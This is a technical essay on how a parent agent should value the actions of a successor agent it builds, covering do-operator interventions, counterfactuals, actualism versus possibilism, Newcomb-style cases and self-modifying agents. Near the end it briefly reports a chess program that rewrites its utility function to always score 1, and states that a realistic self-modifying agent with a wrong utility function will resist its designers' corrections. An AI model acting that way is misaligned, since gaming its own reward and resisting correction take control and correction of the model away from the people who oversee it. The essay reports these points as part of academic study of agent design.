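Simulating the successor's program shows the parent only what that program does. To learn what would follow from some other action, the parent sets A' to an action the program wouldn't choose. The result is a model of a world in which a successor that always plays safe after a tails signal has played risky after one. A natural objection is that no such world could exist, so any number calculated in it is meaningless.

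People often conflate four objections: that the action has probability zero, that the program contradicts its own output, that the successor's records become false, and that no real event corresponds to the intervention. A good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Actions that the program never takes

A parent that conditions on the risky action after a tails signal has to divide by that action's probability, which is zero, so it gets no answer. Classical logic has a similar problem, but gives too many answers. As Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out in a footnote to their draft, a refuted premise implies anything, because "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose the parent proves from the code that the successor won't play risky after tails. It can then prove both "if the successor plays risky after tails, the payout is 1,000" and "if the successor plays risky after tails,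 the payout is 0". An untrusted suggester could present whichever proof suited it.

The do-operator avoids both problems because it doesn't divide by anything and it deletes the rule the parent used to prove that the successor wouldn't play risky. The parent gets 18, as before.

But that 18 depends on the factor for the payout, P(U | S, A'), whose entries someone had to fill in. Suppose the successor can see the coin and the parent learns its model from a log of past games that contains no risky action on tails. One net could set the missing payout to 10 and another could set it to −1,000. Both nets make the same predictions for every game in the log and every game the successor will play without intervention. Yet forcing the risky action is worth 30 in the first net and 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −475 in the second.

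Both values are well defined, but at most one is right. If the parent can determine the correct value from the rules of the game or an experiment, the zero probability does no harm, because it means only that the program never takes the action, not that it is unable to.

### A working program that returns the wrong answer

Suppose the parent also holds the program and the observation fixed. The program is "risky after heads, safe after tails", the signal is tails, and the parent sets A' to risky. The model then seems to contain a program that works correctly but outputs the wrong action.

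The graph is still consistent because the intervention deleted the rule for A', which was the only factor connecting the action to the program. No remaining factor specifies what the program does with a tails signal. The remaining factors each sum to one, so their product is still a probability distribution. Similarly, nobody finds it paradoxical that a working barometer gives a wrong reading when someone pushes its needle down.

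Whether the comparison holds depends on what A' stands for. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) requires the variables in a correct causal model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. Playing cards and playing poker fail this test, because you can't play poker without playing cards. If you hadn't played cards, you wouldn't have played poker, but playing cards didn't cause you to play poker. If A' is the position of a motor, it passes the test, since a motor can jam while the program is intact. If A' is defined as "whatever π' returns for O'", it fails, because that program can only return "safe" for tails.

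The contradiction can also come back through the parent's reasoning. A parent that proves theorems can prove from the successor's code that π'(tails) = safe, and no intervention deletes this mathematical fact. If the parent also keeps A' = π'(O') as an axiom, then setting A' to risky after tails lets it derive risky = safe, then 18 = 20, and then any statement. To avoid this, the parent has to drop the axiom along with the factor.

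Soares follows this in his main proof. His condition that A' = π'(O') with probability 1 describes the world after the parent has installed the program but before any intervention on A'. Functional decision theory can't use the same remedy, because it intervenes on the function's output itself.

### Small miracles and altered pasts

In a deterministic world, the state of the universe long ago and the laws of nature together fix the successor's action, just as the code and the signal do. If the successor had played risky, either that earlier state would have been different or something would have broken a law.

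Gallow describes two standard ways to choose between these. The philosopher David Lewis keeps most of the past and accepts a small miracle, a local violation of the actual laws shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back to the universe's initial conditions. Both approaches change something that the choice doesn't seem to cause.

Gallow uses a pair of bets, adapted from Arif Ahmed, to show how this can mislead a causal decision theorist who is certain that there are no miracles:

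| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is plainly the better choice. But on Lewis's account, whichever bet you take, there would have been a miracle if you had taken the other. If you take a, you get $10 and would have got $11 from b. If you take b, you get $1 and would have got nothing from a. Causal decision theory therefore recommends b either way, and if you follow it, you get $1. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's account.

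A parent can make this mistake without any miracles. Suppose "miracle" in the table is replaced with "hardware fault", the successor's program chooses a, and the parent is certain that the hardware is sound. If the parent takes do(A' = b) to mean that a fault makes the successor choose b, it values b at $11. It then rewrites the program to choose b, and the successor collects $1 instead of $10. The do-operator gives the correct value of $1 for b, because a fault isn't a descendant of A' and so intervening on A' leaves the probability of a fault at zero.

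Gallow's solution works in the same way. A causal counterfactual holds fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence, so if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same. This requires rejecting a principle that standard theories accept, which is that if two things would both have been true, then anything they jointly entail would also have been true. The same initial conditions without a miracle entail the same choice, so no correct model can include the initial conditions, the miracle and the choice as separate variables. Gallow's theory doesn't determine whether there would have been either a miracle or different initial conditions if you had chosen differently.

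The parent's model has a similar gap. The model can include nodes for the code, the signal and a particular fault, such as a power surge, and the parent can still set the action freely, because the motor could jam for some other reason. But the parent can't set the action freely if the model also includes a node for "nothing went wrong between the code and the motor". This matters if the payout depends on whether anything went wrong, as with an insurance policy that pays whenever the action fails to match the code. Gallow considers a bet of this kind and is unsure which side is better. The gap doesn't matter in the coin game, where the payout depends only on the coin and the action.

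### Conditioning on an action while setting it

At the end of his report, Soares translates his proof for unreliable installations into the notation of his earlier paper with Fallenstein. He defines the value of the successor's action a' after the observation o' as

EU'(o', a') = Eₒₐ[U | A' = π'(O'), O' = o', do(A' := a')]

The condition A' = π'(O') is meant to represent that the installation worked, but the expression containing it also sets A'. On the usual reading, the parent first intervenes and then conditions on the rest in the altered model. By then A' is a' and O' is o', so the condition reduces to a' = π'(o').

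If a' is the action that the program prescribes, the condition is automatically true and gives the parent no information about the installation. If a' is off-policy, the successor would have to follow its program and also do something else. This is a contradiction, so the condition has probability zero and the expectation is undefined.

The proof depends on EU'(heads, safe). In the game with the 80% signal, the extra condition leaves this value undefined because the fallback after heads is off-policy. In the main proof, the do-operator defined it.

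We could read the expression more charitably by applying the evidence before the intervention. The parent first learns, in the unaltered world, that the action matched the program, and then asks what a different action would have led to. EU'(heads, safe) is then 20, and there is no contradiction, because the evidence and the intervention concern different versions of the round. But Soares's notation doesn't distinguish the two versions.

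A separate node is clearer. Let I record whether the right code is in place at dawn, with an arrow from the parent's action A to I and another from I to A'. The parent can then calculate

Eₒₐ[U | I = yes, O' = o', do(A' := a')]

Setting the successor's action A' doesn't change whether the installation worked (I), because I comes earlier. The parent can learn that the installation worked and still suppose that the successor takes any action, as long as the installation sometimes works when the successor observes o'. After a heads signal, playing safe is worth 20.

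The new node, I, also corrects a miscount of failures. Suppose the successor sees the coin, so it is worth 35 if its program runs. The installation fails 10% of the time, whatever the coin shows, and a failure leaves in place an old program that always plays safe, which is worth 20. The parent can expect 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 20 = 33.5. But Soares defines a failure as A' ≠ π'(O'). On tails, the old program plays safe just as the new one would have, so his definition counts only the failures on heads, which are 5% of rounds. His formula then gives 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 35 = 34.25, which is 0.75 too high. With I in the graph, the parent uses the 10% installation failure rate and gets 33.5.

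The repair works only if "I = yes" means that the code is in place. If it means that the action is guaranteed to match the code, then a successful installation, a heads signal and a safe action are again impossible together.

### Records of a belief that nobody held

Even if the altered world is consistent, it may contain misleading records. After a tails signal, the successor writes "Probably tails, playing safe" in its log, and then the intervention makes it play risky. A later agent that sees only the action will wrongly take it as evidence of heads, and that mistake can change the payout.

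Suppose a bookkeeping program sees the successor's action but not the coin or the signal. It can use the parent's money to place a side bet that gains 15 if the coin landed heads and loses 45 if it landed tails. When the successor runs normally, a risky action means the coin is 80% likely to be heads, so the bet has an expected value of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 45 = 3. The program therefore bets after every risky action and never after a safe one.

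If the parent forces the risky action, the bookkeeper bets every time on a coin that is still fair, and each bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 45 = −15. E[U | do(A' = risky)] falls from 30 to 15, which is less than the 20 from forcing the safe action.

All of the loss comes from rounds where the signal is tails. After heads, the successor would have played risky anyway, so the bookkeeper's inference is as reliable as usual and the round is worth 42 + 3 = 45. After tails, the bet is worth 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 45 = −33, which lowers the value of the risky action from 18 to −15.

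The answer also depends on what the bookkeeper reads:

| What the bookkeeper knows | When it bets | E[U given do(A' = risky)] |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action | Always | 15 |
| The signal in the successor's log | After heads signals | 31.5 |
| The action, and that the parent forced it | Never | 30 |

As with the skipper, −15 is the correct figure for a secret override but not for a program that openly plays risky after tails. The bookkeeper wouldn't bet on that program's actions, so the −15 includes a loss from a deception that would never happen.

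The parent can handle this by including the bookkeeper in the graph and specifying what it reads. In Soares's proof, this precaution is necessary only for the fallback. The intervention on the other side of his comparison, do(A' := π'(O')), sets the action to the one the successor was going to take, so the successor's log and action agree.

### Which real event the intervention stands for

Something has to make the successor play risky after a tails signal, and each possible cause would change more than the action. The do-operator gives 18 without specifying the cause.

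- An override might need a technician, who costs 3, so the action is worth 15.
- A hardware fault might be twice as likely when the coin shows tails, perhaps because the coin is magnetic. A tails signal makes tails four times as likely as heads, and the fault makes it eight times as likely. The action is then worth (1 × 50 + 8 × 10) / 9, or about 14.4.
- A rewrite gives 18 in this round, but the successor will also play risky after every later tails signal. Each time, it loses 2 compared with playing safe, or about 100 over the next hundred rounds.

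Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study how to match real actions with interventions in a model. In one example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. In their invented figures, a unit of LDL raises a measure of heart disease by 2, and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that contains only the total predicts a rise of 0.5 per extra unit, but adding the unit as LDL raises the measure by 2. "Raise total cholesterol by one unit" therefore has no single effect, and "make the successor play risky" may not have one either.

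Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an obvious response, counting only clean actions as interventions, gives a circular definition. A clean action gives the chosen variable its new value, leaves every other rule in the model unchanged and creates no new dependencies. An action meets this definition exactly when its results match the model's prediction, so any causal Bayes net that fits the ordinary data passes every possible test.

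They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't affect A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A becomes 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well. A parent could defend its ferry model in the same way. If it overrode the ferry on many mornings and storms came on 40% of them instead of 20%, it could say the override had also intervened on the weather. No evidence could then count against its forced values. This is the most serious version of the charge that the intervention is meaningless, and it doesn't depend on impossible worlds.

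The circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each look reasonable:

- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count.

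The only rule that meets all four requirements is the circular one, so a modeller who wants a testable model has to give up one of them. One option is to drop the second requirement and stop checking whether the action disturbed other variables. Omar's action then counts as setting B and refutes Sofia's model, but a clumsy action that disturbs other variables can refute a good model in the same way.

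Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest actions that bring about the change. If researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the participants also start exercising hard to offset the harm, the study no longer shows what smoking alone does. Yet the researchers can't hold everything else fixed, since people who smoke also carry lighters and take breaks. Lewis made the same point about kangaroos. If kangaroos had no tails, their tracks in the sand would have to be different too.

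The simplest way to intervene on a successor might be to flip a relay between its computer and its motor. If the parent names that relay before it sees any results, a hundred trials could refute the claim that forcing the risky action is worth 30. The parent should then add any side effects of the relay to the graph, and not use them later to excuse a failed prediction.

### When the proof needs no real event

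A parent that only wants to approve a successor does not need every value to correspond to a real event. Soares's proof compares the successor's chosen actions with its fallback. The values of the chosen actions must be right, because the successor will take those actions. Where the successor departs from its fallback, the fallback value is only a threshold, and the conclusion follows even if no real event corresponds to it.

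Suppose the model wrongly assigns a value of 0 to playing safe after tails. The successor's suggester can prove that playing risky, at 18, is at least as good, so the successor always plays risky and is worth 30. But the fallback values now average 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The parent can't show that this is at least 20, so it refuses to build the successor. The error therefore makes the parent reject a good successor, but it doesn't give the parent a false guarantee.

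A fallback value that is too high is more dangerous. If the model assigns a value of 100 to playing safe after heads, the suggester can't prove that playing risky is at least as good, so the successor plays safe. The prediction of 100 then applies to rounds that really take place, and the successor will get 20 in each.

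## Whether a successor's later choice is the parent's to set

A parent can have the right value for every action its successor might take and still go wrong by picking the action it likes best and planning as though the successor will take it. In the coin game, the successor that collects a commission of 35 for playing safe always plays safe, which gives the parent 20. Forcing the risky action would give the parent 30. Now suppose someone offers the parent 25 to call off the game, and the parent has no means of forcing anything. It could value building the successor in either of two ways:

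- max over a' of E[U | do(A = build), do(A' = a')] = 30
- E[U | do(A = build)] = 20

A parent that uses the first figure turns down the 25 and ends up with 20, while a parent that uses the second accepts the 25.

The value of 30 is correct for a forced action. The mistake is taking the maximum, which treats the successor's choice as the parent's. If the successor is competent and shares the parent's goals, the parent can safely plan as if it would make the choice itself after seeing O', because the successor will choose the same action. The two calculations lead to different decisions when the successor could do well but won't. Soares's proof avoids this mistake because it sets A' to whatever the successor's policy prescribes.

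### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers disagree about a case with the same structure. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He could accept and write the review, which would be best. But if he accepts, he won't write it, although nothing will prevent him. For illustration, let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

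Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted.

Jackson and Pargetter wrote before Pearl introduced the do-operator, so the following translation isn't theirs. If A is the professor's reply and A' is whether he writes the review, then

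- E[U | do(A = accept), do(A' = write)] = 10
- E[U | do(A = accept)] = 0
- E[U | do(A = decline)] = 5

The possibilist compares 10 with 5, and the actualist compares 0 with 5. Conditioning on his writing the review doesn't settle the matter, because E[U | do(A = accept), A' = write] is also 10 if there is any chance that he writes it. The answer depends on whether the calculation fixes the later act or predicts it. If it predicts that he would write with probability w, accepting is worth 10w, and he should accept only if w is more than one half.

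The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If accepting the review and then not writing it had a value of −1,000 instead of 0, the professor would still be obligated to accept under possibilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write.

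One objection to actualism is that it excuses the professor too easily, since his own laziness removes his obligation to accept. Actualism also seems to give him obligations that he can't jointly fulfil. He ought to decline, because 5 is better than 0, and he ought to accept and write, because 10 is better than 5. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would have no reason to decline.

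Holly Smith, who devised the original version of the case, distinguished two senses in which an agent can do something later. In the weaker sense, the professor can write the review because he can accept now and will then be able to write it. In the stronger sense, he can write it only if wanting to now would ensure that he does it later. Smith came to prefer the stronger sense, because an agent can't make practical use of advice to do something it can't ensure.

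For a parent with a separate successor, the two camps may agree. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson accept that a friend should advise the professor to decline. The friend, too, ought to do the best they can, and no advice they give will get the review written. A parent that can't control its successor is in the friend's position, so a possibilist could also tell it to take the 25. The disagreement is harder to avoid when the successor is the parent's own later self.

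### Planning around one's own later actions

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that acts, receives a percept (an observation that carries some utility) and acts again, until the end of a fixed lifetime. Its policy π gives an action for every history h of past actions and percepts. The value of taking action a next is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

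where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π afterwards. The paper defines three versions, which differ in how the agent predicts the next percept:

- The action-evidential version uses P(e | h, a), conditioning on the next action alone.
- The policy-evidential version uses P(e | h, a, π), conditioning also on every later action that π prescribes.
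- The causal version uses P(e | h, do(a)).

All three versions require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that after every history it picks the action with the highest value at that point. An agent therefore can't plan on a later action that it would reject when the time came. The causal version applies the do-operator to later actions, but only to work out which one the later self will choose. The paper doesn't cover every failing like the professor's, since its agent has the same utilities throughout its life.

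Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the whole later policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as setting the next action, because a later intervention provides no evidence about an earlier percept. Causal decision theory therefore has no separate policy version.

In one of their examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay to influence its later choice. Before the predictor fills the boxes, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time when there is no contract. If the agent signs, the predictor expects it to take one box and puts $1 million in the opaque box.

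| Plan | Either evidential version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent believes that if it refuses, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, whatever it does later. It predicts that it will take both boxes after refusing and one box after signing, so it expects $501,000 from refusing and $700,000 from signing, and it signs. The evidential agents refuse the contract and take one box, so the causal agent pays $300,000 to get its later self to do what they do without paying. The contract makes taking one box $1,000 better than taking both, but it doesn't force the later choice.

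The two evidential versions can disagree when a later choice is evidence about something earlier. In another example, the agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. Illness has a utility of −10, and seeing a doctor, who can prevent it, has a utility of −4. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it's healthy, so it values staying away at −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor.

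That second figure depends on an odd detail of the model. Agents that fall ill without meeting a kitten still make a second yes-or-no choice that has no effect, and the calculation counts it as evidence too. Without that choice, staying away is worth about −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent also goes to the doctor.

### Who chooses after a rewrite

An agent that can rewrite itself may not be the one that carries out its plan. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give each action two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways to value such an action:

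| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy that makes the later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either the present or the future one |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that the action installs |

Suppose the successor in the coin game will see the coin. A parent that would choose well itself, but uses the ignorant value function, evaluates every program as if the parent would make the later choice. It therefore values all four programs at 35, including the one that plays safe on heads and risky on tails, which yields only 15. The realistic value function gives the correct values of 35, 30, 20 and 15. Of the three value functions, only the realistic one always accounts for how a present action can change the policy that makes later choices.

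An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may seriously damage itself by accident. A hedonistic agent has a reason to modify itself. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, which gives the highest possible value under its hedonistic value function. A realistic agent wouldn't exploit the bug, because its later self would no longer try to win and would score worse by the present utility function.

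The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it installs will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value to do so. But that result also holds for an ignorant agent, which sees no gain in any modification, so an agent can leave itself unmodified without understanding who will make its later choices.

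The theorem assumes that the agent knows which policy each action installs, and that percepts don't depend on the agent's modifications. The second assumption rules out cases where a skipper hears about the ferry's new program or a predictor reads it. The agent's original utility function may also be wrong, and a realistic agent will then resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

### Later actions with causes of their own

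*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses separate nodes for an action and the decision that causes it. A decision node represents the situation in which the agent decides, including the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention. It is the action's only direct cause, but it can have other effects, such as a facial expression that reveals the intention. For the ferry, a single decision node could replace both B' and π'.

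An agent that is deciding now needs a graph in which its present options are free. Spohn obtains one by removing the decision node at which the agent currently stands:

1. Draw an arrow from each cause of that node to each of its effects.
2. Draw an arrow from each action the agent is now deciding on to the node's other effects, even those that happen before the action.
3. Delete every arrow into the actions the agent is now deciding on.

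Spohn calls the result the truncated reduction of the graph. The third step is Pearl's cut, applied only to actions the agent is deciding on now. Later actions keep their own decision nodes as causes. Spohn has a single agent in mind, but the same procedure suits a parent and its successor. The parent's action A becomes free tonight, while the successor's action A' still depends on the decision the successor will make at dawn. A' becomes free only if the parent settles it tonight, as it does by hard-wiring it.

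Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why the time of the decision matters. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. It would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. If you decide at noon, the scan is over and you have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to form the intention honestly. But if you decide tonight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking. The second step then adds an arrow from the drinking back to the reading, which makes drinking the best option. Spohn stresses that this arrow represents a common cause and doesn't mean that drinking changes the past.

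This solution requires a decision that rules out any reconsideration. If Professor Procrastinate could make such a decision about the review tonight, he should accept, but he will decide again at his desk. Spohn also uses the method to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He admits that this defense may have a weakness, since it requires the agent to have been committed to one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it.

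If the decision does come later, Spohn argues, choosing a rule for it and predicting it amount to the same thing, because the beliefs and desires in the later situation already determine the action. A parent that is still writing its successor's code has more freedom, since it can change those desires, but it can't install every rule it would like. When Spohn looks for his lost glasses, for example, the best rule would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. A successor that gets only the 80% signal can't follow the rule "risky on heads, safe on tails" either, so the parent shouldn't value the successor as if it could.

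### A test of real control

One way to settle the dispute would be to set A' only where the parent has a real option that fixes A' regardless of O'. If the parent can hard-wire the successor with the commission, it may use the 30 and refuse the offer of 25. Otherwise it has to predict that the successor will play safe. The parent must also be able to take that option tonight, because an override switch that someone has to decide to use at dawn only adds another later choice to predict.

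People who favour intervening can object that this rule forbids too much. Soares's proof compares playing risky after heads with playing safe after heads, even when the parent can't make the successor play safe. Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), distinguish evaluating an option from selecting the set of options to consider. On this distinction, the parent can calculate the value of do(A' = a') for any action without treating that action as one of its own options. So the rule should restrict only maximisation, allowing the parent to maximise over A' only where it can fix A'.

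A possibilist might object that predicting your own bad choice can help bring it about. The agent that presses a red or green button twice and forgets the first press can't fix the second press, so the rule requires it to predict that press. If it expects red, it presses red and gets $5, but if it could treat both presses as a single choice, it would press green twice and get $10. The same code makes both presses on the same information, so the agent has a better claim to control the second press than the professor has to control his writing. A functional decision theorist would say the agent does control the second press, although no physical act by the agent fixes it.

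People who favour prediction can object that the rule is unnecessary even when the parent has control. An option that fixes A' is already one of the values of A, so the parent can evaluate do(A = install "always risky") directly, which also accounts for failed installations. This objection seems right for the parent's final comparison.

The rule also leaves out partial influence. Suppose the successor with the commission sees the coin, and the parent offers it a bonus of 6 for playing risky. On heads, the successor now values the risky action at 56 and the safe one at 55, so it plays risky. On tails, it values them at 16 and 55, so it plays safe. After paying the bonus, the parent gets 44 on heads and 20 on tails, averaging 32. This beats the 30 it would get by hard-wiring the risky action, even though the bonus doesn't fix A'. To find this option, the parent has to predict how the successor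 will respond.

A parent may find a cleverer successor too hard to predict, but it can't solve that problem by setting the successor's choice in its own model. If the parent knows only that the successor will see the coin, and nothing about the successor's goals, the game could be worth anything from 15 to 35. Knowing that the risky action would be worth 30 if forced doesn't narrow that range.
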